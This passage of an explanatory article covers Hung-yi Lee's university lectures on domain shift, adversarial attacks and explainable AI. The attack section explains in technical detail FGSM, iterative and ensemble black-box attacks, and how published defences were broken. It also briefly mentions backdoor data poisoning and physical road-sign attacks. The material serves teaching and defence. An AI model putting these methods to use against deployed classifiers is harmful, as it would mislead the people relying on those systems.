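# Hung-yi Lee's lectures on adversarial attacks, explainable AI and domain shift, 2019–2022

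## What were these lectures, and why did they say accuracy is not enough?

Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) is a professor at National Taiwan University in Taipei who works on speech and language processing. He publishes his Mandarin machine-learning lectures on YouTube. Between 2019 and 2022, his course included lectures on how a model can score very well on its test and still fail the people who use it, a problem beginners tend to meet late. Somebody may build inputs to fool the model, its right answers may rest on bad reasons, or the data may change after training, which is called domain shift. Domain shift illustrates Lee's point most plainly because it requires neither an attacker nor a theory of explanation.

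### The course and its audience

Lee earned his doctorate in Taipei in 2012 and spent part of 2013 and 2014 as a visiting scientist at MIT, according to his National Taiwan University staff page, *Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅)*. By October 2019 his channel held recordings of two courses and had more than 4 million views and 48,000 subscribers, figures he gave on an older university homepage. That page also links to a newspaper story about 400 students taking his course at once.

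In spring 2021, Lee taught a Mandarin class and an English class alongside each other. *Machine Learning (ML) 2021* (Lee, 2021) includes a diagram of how the English lectures were produced. Speech recognition transcribed his Mandarin, machine translation turned the text into English, and a synthetic voice read it out, with teaching assistants and an expert correcting the output. The English class ran a week behind the Mandarin one. The course had no prerequisite test, enrolment limit or exam, and students could do all of it online.

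Students earned a C− for running the sample code unchanged and an A− for following the written guidance. An A+ required some independent thinking. Only the best ten of fifteen assignments counted. Explanation, attack and adaptation had one assignment each, so a student could skip all three and still get full marks.

In *機器學習課程速覽* ("a quick tour of the machine-learning course"), Lee told his 2022 students that the recorded lectures were already online and that class time would go to new material unrelated to the homework. According to the schedule in National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2022 Spring* (2022), students prepared for the 13 May class by watching the 2021 video on adaptation, so the 2022 course reused the previous year's lecture on domain shift. The class itself covered self-supervised learning, which is training on unlabelled data. A teaching assistant had used the two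 previous classes to cover attacks on text models.

The recordings reached viewers well beyond the enrolled students. Lee's 2019 homepage directed people who could not reach YouTube to copies that someone had uploaded to Bilibili, a Chinese video site. *李宏毅2021春季机器学习课程课件及作业* (2021), a GitHub repository with a dated log, followed the 2021 course from March to June and re-posted its slides and homework for learners in mainland China. One of the repository's two chat groups was full. The log entry for 1 April adds older videos on topics that Lee did not plan to teach again, and the entry for domain adaptation is dated 6 May, two weeks before the scheduled class.

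Datawhale's *Update README.md* explains that the Chinese open-learning community considered its notes on Lee's 2017 course outdated and rewrote them based on his 2021 course. Star History's *datawhalechina/leedl-tutorial* recorded 16,500 stars and 3,100 forks on GitHub for the new tutorial by April 2026. According to an undated National Taiwan University staff listing, *Principal Investigator*, Lee has more than 350,000 YouTube subscribers.

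None of this measures learning. Starring a repository takes one click, a subscriber may never watch, and totals for a channel or repository do not separate the lecture on domain shift from the one on regression. 簡's notes on the 2022 course, *機器學習 2022*, are better evidence, but they show only that the message reached at least one learner. They include the warning that accuracy may collapse when training and test images come from different distributions.

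### Some vocabulary

In his overview slides, Lee summarizes machine learning as looking for a function. A function takes an input and returns an output, and one that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list is a classifier. In deep learning, the function is a neural network, a long layered formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters.

A network is trained on labelled examples, called the training data. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on those examples. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that parameter is increased slightly. Training changes the parameters by a small step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the loss stops falling or someone decides to stop. Accuracy is the share of right answers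 on test data, which are examples not used in training.

A network with a low loss on its training data and a high loss on its test data may have overfitted, meaning that it has fitted quirks of the training examples. More data and a less flexible model both help. 簡's notes on Lee's troubleshooting guide give another possible cause, mismatch, in which the training and test data come from different distributions, so they contain different kinds of examples or the same kinds in different proportions. 簡 adds that tuning the model will not fix this.

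### "Not only pursuing accuracy"

Lee grouped six of the fifteen 2022 lectures under the heading 進階課題, "advanced topics", with the line 不只是追求正確率, "not only pursuing accuracy". The anomaly detection lecture is about getting a classifier to answer "I do not know" when an input belongs to none of its classes. The explainable AI lecture uses the example of a classifier that told two families of cartoon monsters apart with 98.4% accuracy, but for a silly reason. In the lecture on adversarial attacks, a classifier labels a slightly altered image of a cat as a starfish. The other three lectures cover domain adaptation, network compression, and life-long learning, in which a model has to learn new tasks without losing the old ones.

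The six topics all concern things the usual test score does not measure, but not all of them are dangers. Compression is included because a large model will not fit on a small device, where Lee wants to run it for speed and privacy.

The domain adaptation slide shows little more than a digit classifier's accuracy, which is 99.5% on data like its training data and 57.5% on digits with different colours.

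### Where 57.5% comes from

The figures come from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), by Ganin and Lempitsky of the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology. They started with MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits on a plain background, and made a second set, MNIST-M, by combining each digit with a random patch of a colour photograph. Each pixel in the new image is the absolute difference between the two originals, $I_{out} = |I_1 - I_2|$, so the digit appears as a region where the photograph's colours are inverted. People can still read the digits with hardly any extra effort, but a network trained only on MNIST classified 57.49% of them correctly.

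Lee captions the solution "Learn to ignore colors", which understates the difficulty. In MNIST-M, the background and the stroke are no longer uniform, so the network has to find the digit before it can ignore the colors.

The source of the 99.5% is less clear. The preprint's table has no score for the MNIST-trained network on ordinary MNIST. The nearest match is 99.51%, from a different experiment in which a larger network was trained and tested on MNIST, so Lee's slide seems to compare two different networks. This matters little, because even small networks get about 99% on MNIST. A bigger discrepancy is that the slide links to the conference paper of the same title, in which Ganin and Lempitsky (2015) reported 52.25% for the unadapted network, a larger drop than the one Lee taught.

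### Three kinds of shift

In the 2021 lecture *Domain Adaptation*, Lee uses "source domain" for where the labelled training data come from and "target domain" for where the model has to work. He describes three ways the two can differ. The inputs may look different, as with the coloured digits. The labels may come in different proportions, such as equal numbers of every digit in training but mostly one digit in use. Or the labels may change meaning, so that an image that counts as a "0" in one domain is a "1" in the other.

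How to handle domain shift depends on what data is available from the target domain. With a few labelled examples, Lee advises training on the source and then fine-tuning (training a little further) on the target, taking care not to overfit those few examples. With a lot of unlabelled target data, one can try domain adversarial training, which takes up most of the lecture. But unlabelled data cannot help if the labels have changed meaning, because the images are the same as before and don't show that "0" is now "1".

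### Domain adversarial training

The method splits an ordinary classifier into two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the label predictor uses them to predict the digit. Ganin and Lempitsky attached a third network to the features, a domain classifier, which predicts whether the image came from the source or target domain. Training it requires no digit labels for the target images, because we already know which domain each image came from.

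If the domain classifier cannot tell the piles apart, the features have lost whatever distinguished photo-textured digits from plain ones, and a label predictor that learned on the source has a chance of working on the target. Lee writes the three objectives with $L$ for the loss on source digits and $L_d$ for the loss on guessing the domain:

- the label predictor minimises $L$;
- the domain classifier minimises $L_d$;
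- the feature extractor minimises $L - L_d$, so it tries to keep the digits readable while making the domain hard to guess.

The extractor needs both halves of its objective. Lee wrote "always zero?" next to its task of "fooling" the domain classifier. An extractor that outputs zeros for every image would fool any domain classifier perfectly but be useless. The term $L$ rules that out, because all-zero output contains no information about which digit is in the image.

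Ganin and Lempitsky trained all three networks at once with standard software by inserting a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the forward pass unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass, so the same step that improves the domain classifier pushes the extractor in the opposite direction. They raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 because early on the domain classifier has barely been trained and its gradients are mostly noise. Each batch had 128 images, half from each domain.

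### The question mark

Lee's third formula ends in a question mark, and he printed no explanation beside it. The problem is probably that maximising $L_d$ is the wrong objective. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a domain classifier that gives each domain a probability of one half for every image has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, per image. One that gives the correct domain a probability of 1% has a loss of $\ln 100$, about 4.6. An extractor trained to maximise $L_d$ will therefore favour the second case. But a classifier that is wrong every time has still separated the domains perfectly, since reversing its answers would make them all correct, so the features still contain all the domain information the extractor was supposed to remove.

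In practice, this is probably less of a problem than the formula suggests, because the domain classifier is training too. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a saddle point, where the domain classifier is the best one possible for the current features. Such a classifier never does worse than chance, since it could always flip its predictions. With equal numbers of examples from each domain, the highest loss the extractor can force on it is $\ln 2$, when the two sets of features coincide. The objection matters when the domain classifier lags behind. To guard against that, the longer journal paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), applied the gradual $\lambda$ only to the extractor and trained the domain classifier at full strength from the start.

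The extractor could also have its own loss. In an appendix to the preprint, Ganin and Lempitsky swapped the domain labels for the extractor's step, which can give stronger gradients early on, but they saw no significant improvement. Swapped labels still reward the extractor for making the domain classifier confidently wrong. Rewarding it when the classifier's outputs are near one half would be closer to the actual goal.

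### How much accuracy comes back

On Lee's example, adaptation lifted accuracy from 57.49% to 81.49% in the preprint. A network that trained on MNIST-M with its labels got 98.91%, so the method recovered a bit more than half of what the shift had cost. The conference paper, with different training runs, has these results:

| Trained on | Tested on | No adaptation | With adaptation | Trained on target labels |
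|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% |
| Synthetic numbers | SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% |
| Synthetic traffic signs | GTSRB (photographed traffic signs) | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% |

(For the top row Ganin and Lempitsky put the recovered share of the gap at 52.9%. Their own three figures give about 56%.)

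These are small networks from a decade ago, and the table leaves out the pair that failed. Going from MNIST to SVHN, the adapted network did no better than the unadapted one, which got about 25%. Going from SVHN to MNIST, which is in the table, adaptation worked. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* attributes the difference to SVHN's house numbers being more varied than MNIST digits. A network trained on house numbers already mixes the two domains in its features, while one trained only on MNIST keeps them too far apart for the adversarial step to bring together.

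A user without target labels would need some way to notice such a failure. Ganin and Lempitsky suggested checking that the label predictor's error on the source is low and the domain classifier's error is high, since neither check needs target labels. They found that this pattern generally accompanied success.

Homework 11 gave students a practical reason to study domain shift. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW11* (2023), a sheet by the teaching assistants, describes a hypothetical task in a 3D environment where real images are hard and expensive to label, and presents simulated images as the alternative. The synthetic numbers and traffic signs in the table involve the same trade-off, since they are cheaper to label but introduce a domain shift. Students competed on Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, and in 2023 they also handed in their code and a report.

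### What alignment leaves undone

Lee followed the method with a slide headed "Limitation". It shows source and target features that overlap well, but their classes do not line up, and the boundary that the label predictor learned from the source runs straight through the target data.

The theory behind the method has room for exactly this. Ganin and Lempitsky cite a bound on the target error of a label predictor $h$:

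$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d(S,T) + C$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source, $d(S,T)$ measures how far apart the two domains are, and $C$ does not depend on $h$. Adversarial training shrinks $d(S,T)$. But $C$ reflects how well any single predictor could do on both domains at once, which depends on the features. A feature extractor that maps the target's 3s onto the source's 8s lowers $d$ but raises $C$.

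A small distance between domains is not always necessary, either. On Amazon product reviews, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* reproduces an earlier finding about mSDA, a method that learns features by reconstructing corrupted inputs. mSDA clearly helps a classifier move between domains, even though it makes the domains easier to tell apart than they were in the raw data. Adding adversarial training to mSDA reduced the distance and improved the results further, so the two methods are at least compatible.

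Lee proposes using the label predictor's confidence to address the boundary problem. The predictor's output has low entropy when it is concentrated on one class, which usually means the point is far from a boundary, and high entropy when it is spread over all five classes in his drawing, which means the point is close to one. Training can therefore push unlabelled target points towards low entropy, and Lee cites DIRT-T as a method that does this. The risk is that a point may move away from the boundary on the wrong side, leaving the network confidently wrong.

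All of this assumes plenty of target data and the same classes in both domains. Lee mentions universal domain adaptation for cases where the classes differ. For cases with very little unlabelled target data, perhaps only the image to be classified, he lists test-time training. This method adjusts the model on the test input before classifying it, using a side task that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far the image has been rotated.

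Lee uses the term domain generalization for cases where no data from the target domain are available, and illustrates it with cats and dogs in several visual styles. If the training data cover several styles, a model can learn what they share. If they cover only one, about the only option is to create others by distorting the training images and hope that the results resemble the target domain.

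## How did Lee teach students to attack and defend a classifier?

Adversarial attacks are deliberate, whereas domain shift need not be. In his 2019 slides, Lee gave this as the reason to study them, arguing that a model in use must not only be strong but also 應付來自人類的惡意, "cope with malice from humans". His examples were spam filtering, malware detection and network intrusion detection, where somebody gains when the model is wrong. He kept the theme in 2021, when the second of his two videos had a subtitle about whether neural networks can escape humanity's bottomless malice. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW10 Adversarial Attack* (2023) still recommended that video. The lectures concentrated on images and audio until a teaching assistant turned to text in *Attacks in NLP* (姜, 2022).

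### Training turned round

Lee's 2021 slides, *Adversarial Attack*, show how small changes to a photograph of a cat can make ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, mislabel it. The network labels the original "tiger cat" with a confidence score of 0.64, but it labels one altered version "star fish" with a score of 1.00 and another "keyboard" with 0.98. Lee had to multiply the difference between the original and the "star fish" version by 50 to make it visible on the slide.

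Finding such a change is ordinary training with the roles swapped. Training holds the images still and adjusts the parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image. Write $x^0$ for the original image, $x$ for the altered one, $y$ for the network's output on $x$, $\hat{y}$ for the correct label, and $e$ for a measure of how far apart two answers are, such as cross-entropy. An attacker who wants any wrong answer (a non-targeted attack) minimises

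$$L(x) = -e(y, \hat{y})$$

and one who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "star fish" (a targeted attack), minimises

$$L(x) = -e(y, \hat{y}) + e(y, y^{target}).$$

Either way the image has to stay close to the original, so the full problem is

$$x^* = \arg\min_{d(x^0,\,x)\,\le\,\varepsilon} L(x),$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit.

The attacker starts from $x^0$ and takes small steps against the gradient, as in training, but computes the gradient for the pixel values instead of the parameters. If a step takes the image past the limit, the attacker replaces it with the nearest allowed image. This is easy when the limit applies to each pixel value separately. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the attacker resets a value that started at 100 and reached 111 to 108.

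There is more than one way to measure the size of the change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change. If an attacker changes only one pixel, by 8, both norms are 8. If the attacker instead changes four pixels by 4 each, the L2 norm is still $\sqrt{4 \times 4^2} = 8$, but the L-infinity norm is 4. The first change might show up as a dot, and the second probably would not. Lee draws the same contrast and notes that the measure has to take human perception into account. The homework used L-infinity, although neither norm is a model of human vision.

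### The fast gradient sign method

Lee's simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM throws away the size of each slope, keeps its sign, and takes one step of size $\varepsilon$:

$$x = x^0 + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big)$$

$J$ is the model's ordinary loss, which the attacker wants to raise. (Lee's version has a minus sign because his $L$ is already the negated loss.) Every value in the image moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed, in a single step, so the image never has to be brought back within the limit.

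Suppose a score is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and $\varepsilon = 8$. To raise the score, FGSM moves the inputs by +8, −8 and +8, which adds $4 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 8$. In general, the score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the rise grows with the number of inputs even though each input still moves by only $\varepsilon$.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs rather than three. Under FGSM, their contributions all add up in the same direction, while those of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. If all 3,072 weights were equally large, FGSM would move the score about 55 times as far as typical random noise ($\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$). This fits a sketch near the end of Lee's slides, under the heading "What happened?". It shows Persian cats and Egyptian cats in a random direction from the cat photograph,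 but in the attack's direction a keyboard comes right after the tiger cat.

Because real networks are not weighted sums, the slope may change during a long step. Iterative FGSM therefore takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient signs each time and clipping any change that exceeds the limit.

### Why hiding the model does not protect it

All of this requires the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's parameters. A company that offers its classifier only through an online service keeps those parameters private. Lee wrote, "Are we safe if we do not release model?" and answered no. The attacker trains a proxy model on the same data, uses the proxy's parameters to create adversarial images, and sends those images to the hidden target.

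As evidence, Lee cites *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016). The researchers took 100 photographs that five well-known networks all classified correctly, built non-targeted attacks against one network at a time, and tested the resulting images on the other four. VGG-16 correctly classified 19% of the images built against ResNet-152, and GoogLeNet 11%. Images built against GoogLeNet transferred least well, but they still cut ResNet-152's accuracy to 39%. Targeted attacks were much harder to transfer. The second network usually misclassified the image, but hardly ever gave it the label the attacker had chosen.

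Attacking several proxies at once solved much of this problem. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), an image that fools every model in a group is more likely to fool another one. With such an ensemble attack, Liu and colleagues got a model outside the group to assign the intended label to a large share of targeted images. They also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels.

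An attacker without the training data can instead send the target some images, collect its outputs, and train the proxy on both. Liu and colleagues credit this method to Papernot and colleagues.

Hiding the parameters still gives some protection, though. The average change in these transfer experiments was about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255 (a root mean square over all values), nearly three times the maximum change that Lee's homework later allowed for any value. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2, the images still fooled the network they were built for but transferred poorly. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the share that transfers can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

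### Why do such images exist at all?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had supposed that they were too nonlinear, with odd pockets of inputs where the answer flips. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easy to train, and in a linear model the effects of many tiny changes to the input add up. Two findings support this explanation. Purely linear models are vulnerable too, and one that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong after FGSM. FGSM also works on deep networks, even though it assumes linearity.

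The assumption itself has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a direct check that counts how often a network's output bends along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The linear account predicts no bends, but there were many, significantly more than in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the account but not a looser one, since the output can bend slightly many times and still change fairly steadily.

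Under the heading "The attack is so easy! Why?", Lee sent students to a different explanation, from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. On their account the network has learned something true about the data that people can't see. Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$, meaning any number computed from the image, is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

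$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has done the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. An attacker can then flip the ones that are not.

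The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images in a class got the same wrong label, so the features a person could see were consistently paired with the wrong class. A network trained on this version got 43.7% right. The networks must have learned from the invisible changes, and what they learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

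This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because two networks trained on similar data learn similar invisible features. Goodfellow's group had attributed transfer to perturbations aligning with the models' weights, but Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were nearly perpendicular.

In a second experiment that bears on the disagreement, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was considerably harder to fool. If linearity alone explained why attacks work, changing only the data should not have helped so much. The two accounts are partly compatible, since linearity could explain how small changes add up and features could explain why the same changes work on many models.

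Invisible features also do not explain every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that do not use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible features are, because really useful features should also be enough for learning good general-purpose representations. The "not bugs" in Ilyas and colleagues' title was therefore too strong, although the 63.3% still needs explaining.

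### Stickers, signs and poisoned data

Lee also covered attacks in the physical world. These are harder because a printed pattern has to work in more than one photograph, cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. One of his examples was a road sign that a driver-assistance system misread as an 85-mph limit.

An attacker can also interfere during training. In a backdoor attack, someone adds altered images to the training data so that the trained model misclassifies one chosen picture, for instance as a dog. Lee advised students to "be careful of unknown dataset".

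### Passive defence

The easiest defense is to clean the input and leave the network unchanged. When Lee slightly blurred the attacked cat photo, the classifier's answer went from "keyboard" with a score of 0.98 back to "tiger cat" with 0.37. Blurring the clean photo also lowered its score, from 0.64 to 0.45, which he labelled "Side Effect!". Image compression has the same drawback. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that, in earlier work, stronger JPEG compression removed more of the attack but also damaged clean images more.

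The slides list two further defenses. One uses a generator (a network that produces images) to redraw the input before it reaches the classifier. The other resizes the image and pads its edges at random, so the attacker can't know exactly what the classifier will receive.

By the time Lee showed these defences in 2021, others had already broken most of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven worked mainly by making the gradient hard to compute. Inputs that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual attacks could not find them.

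To attack through a filter such as JPEG compression, which has no usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues applied the real filter in the forward pass and treated it as leaving the image unchanged in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it is good enough over many steps if the filter barely changes the image. Ordinary blurring does not need this approximation, because an attacker can differentiate through it.

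Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws and looking for a change that worked on nearly all of them. The designers of the resizing defence had called an attack over so many patterns computationally impossible. The designers' own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and the averaged attack left it with 0.0%. Accuracy also fell to 0% with the best of five image transformations, which included JPEG compression. Defense-GAN, the generator defence on Lee's slide, kept 55% accuracy, but only on handwritten digits, and Athalye and colleagues thought it survived because of flaws in how it searched for a matching image, not because of the idea behind it.

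These attackers knew the defence. Blurring may well stop an attacker who doesn't know it is being used, as in Lee's example, but a defender who relies on that depends on secrecy, and blurring is one of the first things an attacker would guess. Lee's slides include the side effect but omit this larger weakness, which makes passive defence look better than it was.

### Adversarial training

Lee called the alternative proactive defence. The defender trains a model, attacks every training image, gives the attacked images their correct labels, adds them to the training set and trains again. The defender then repeats the process because the updated model has new weak spots.

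Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training on handwritten digits. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and error on clean digits also fell slightly. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error at 86% to 90%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial image, its confidence in the wrong answer was still high, averaging 81.4%.

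But they both trained and tested against FGSM. Lee warned in his 2019 slides that a model trained on attack A stops A but not B, and in 2021 he left it as a question: "Can it deal with new algorithm?" Athalye and colleagues describe a defence with this weakness. It combined adversarial training with an unusual way of encoding pixels, and kept 80% accuracy against the attack used in its training, but a stronger attack reduced that to 30%.

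The same paper has a case that goes against Lee's warning. Madry and colleagues had trained a CIFAR-10 network on a strong iterative attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate their claims about it. The network kept 47% accuracy under attack, which is still poor for a task where an undefended network gets 95% of clean images right. So a model trained on attack A can hold up against attack B if A was strong enough, at least while the attacker keeps to the same kind of limit. Athalye and colleagues note that protection against small L-infinity changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

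Researchers have not found a complete defence since. Ciravegna (2026) told students in Turin, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, that "we still don't know how to completely defend from them". The claim comes from a teaching slide and is not backed by measurements, but it agrees with the state of research when Lee was teaching.

### Homework 10

The teaching assistants had students do the attacking. In National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW10 Adversarial Attack* (2021), each student received 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 from each class, and could change any value by at most 8. That is the same limit as in the 47% result above. The target was hidden on the course's own judging server, JudgeBoi, which reported how many images the target still got right. Students could download ready-trained networks as proxies, but had five submissions a day and had to keep their choice of proxies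 to themselves. ("Please do not attempt to attack JudgeBoi, thank you.")

aaricis, in *李宏毅-ML2022-HW10-Attack*, a write-up by a learner outside the university, gives the thresholds for the following year. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker.

| Level | 2021 | Suggested method | 2022 | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.65 | FGSM (the sample code) | 0.70 | FGSM (the sample code) |
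| Medium | 0.38 | Iterative FGSM | 0.50 | Iterative FGSM on an ensemble |
| Strong | 0.18 | Ensemble attack | 0.30 | Ensemble, with momentum or better-chosen proxies |
| Boss | 0.05 | Ensemble, "with some techniques or luck" | 0.15 | The same, with random resizing and padding |

To pass the 2021 boss level, students had to make the target classifier do worse than guessing. They earned 6 of the 10 points for running the sample code and handing it in.

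In 2022 the assistants added defences to the hidden model, which may be why the thresholds went up even though the suggested attacks had become stronger. Momentum carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next step. Lee's slides present random resizing as a defence, but here it helps the attacker, because a change that still works after resizing depends less on the details of one proxy.

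aaricis reached 0% accuracy with the ensemble attacks, but on the proxies, since only enrolled students could submit to JudgeBoi. The published code also has a slip that this number would never reveal. It divides the running total by the number of models after adding each one, instead of once at the end, so in the ensemble of fifteen networks the last one carries about 93% of the weight. Beating your own proxies is the easy part, and the hidden target was there to test the rest.

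The 2022 homework also had a question on defence, in which students attacked one picture of a dog with plain FGSM. In aaricis's run, the proxy model classified the attacked image as a cat, then as a dog again after JPEG compression. Students then had to choose why compression keeps accuracy high, and one option was "it reduces the noise". That option fairly describes what happens to an FGSM image made without compression in mind. An attacker who expected compression could use the trick from 2018 to build a change that survives it.

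## What did Lee say explanations are for, and can they be trusted?

A test score doesn't show whether a classifier's reasons are good or bad, so its accuracy can mislead people even when nobody attacks it. In *Explainable Machine Learning*, his slides for the 2021 lecture, Lee wrote "Correct answers ≠ Intelligent" and listed several reasons for wanting explanations. The law requires lenders to explain their models. Lives depend on a diagnosis model, so Lee asked whether it can be a black box, a system whose workings nobody can read. A court has to know that its model does not discriminate. If a self-driving car suddenly behaves strangely, somebody has to find out why. The last reason is for the people who build models: "I know why the answers are wrong, so I can fix it."

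All of these uses depend on the explanation being true. A false one will lead an engineer to repair the wrong thing or a borrower to contest the wrong thing. But when Lee states the goal a few slides later, he doesn't say that the explanation has to be true.

### Cutting the feet to fit the shoes

One way to avoid black boxes is to use a linear model, which is a weighted sum, so its weights show how much each input counts. Lee objected that linear models are not very powerful. He compared rejecting a better model because it is a black box to cutting the feet to fit the shoes (削足適履), and proposed keeping the deep network and making it explainable.

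Lee considered decision trees as a compromise. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of simple questions, so a person can follow the path to an answer, and it can capture patterns that a linear model can't. But in practice a tree can be far too big to read ("A tree can still be terrible!"), and Lee added that "we use a forest", meaning many trees at once.

The shoe argument works only if the powerful model really is better. Later in the same lecture, Lee showed a network whose excellent score meant very little.

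### "Comfortable"

Lee suggested, as "my two cents", that an explanation should "make people (your customers, your boss, yourself) comfortable". He did not think explaining a model required knowing completely how it works, because we trust the decisions of humans without completely knowing how brains work.

His evidence was a psychology experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached people at a university copying machine and asked to go first, giving no reason, a real reason, or an empty one. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares who agreed:

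| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Lee's slide shows only the results for small favours, where the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference. Even at face value, then, the experiment supports Lee's thesis only when little is at stake, which is not the case for loans, diagnoses and court decisions.

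It is also weak evidence about small favours. The jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistical critique, puts the standard error of that 33-point gap at about 14 points. The critique also describes a partial replication by Folkes in 1985 that did not reproduce the result. Participants were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt sick, so they apparently listened to the reason. But Folkes had changed the wording, which makes the failure less decisive.

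The comparison with brains shows that trust can't require complete understanding, since we trust people without fully understanding how their brains work, but it doesn't show that comfort is enough for trust. We trust a doctor partly because of the doctor's training and record of results, and we can ask for a second opinion.

### Which pixels mattered?

Lee divided explanations into local ones ("Why do you think this image is a cat?") and global ones ("What does a 'cat' look like?"). This was lecture 9 in the 2022 numbering, and its assignment was homework 9.

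Occlusion, the simplest local method, means covering one part of the image, running the classifier again, and measuring how much its output changes. If the score for "cat" drops sharply when a patch hides the face, the face mattered. The same idea works on text, with a word deleted instead. The classifier has to run again for every patch, and the result depends on the patch's size and what it is filled with.

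A saliency map replaces the patch with a tiny change to one pixel. Lee wrote $e$ for the loss on one example and $x_n$ for one pixel value, and measured the pixel's importance by

$$\left|\frac{\Delta e}{\Delta x}\right| \approx \left|\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_n}\right|.$$

One backward pass through the network computes this number for every pixel, and plotting the numbers as brightness gives the saliency map. The map shows only the size of the gradient at each pixel, while FGSM uses the sign of the same gradient and ignores its size.

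Using the loss has a small drawback, because it requires the correct label, which a user in the field doesn't have. Many other researchers use the gradient of a class score instead.

### Pokémon and Digimon

Lee's main example was a classifier that distinguished Pokémon from Digimon. It was 98.4% accurate on test images, close to its 98.9% on training images. Lee's saliency maps then showed that the important pixels were in the background instead of on the creatures.

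The cause was the file format. All the Pokémon images were PNG files, and most of the Digimon images were JPEGs. The PNG files had transparent backgrounds, which turned black when the program loaded them, so the network had learned to classify images with black backgrounds as Pokémon.

More test images from the same two collections would not have revealed this, since they would have had the same backgrounds. The map showed where the network was sensitive, but somebody still had to look at the files to learn why. A direct check would be to give every image the same background and train again. The fall in accuracy would show how much the network had relied on colour. When Lee retold the story in 2022, he left the repair for later, saying, "I will let you know the story after fixing the mistake."

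This case counts against the "comfortable" thesis. The explanation was useful because it was unwelcome. A map that highlighted ears and tails would have pleased people but left the fault in place.

### Better maps

Saliency maps are often speckled, with bright dots scattered over pixels that look irrelevant. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages them:

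$$E_{sg}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+g_i),$$

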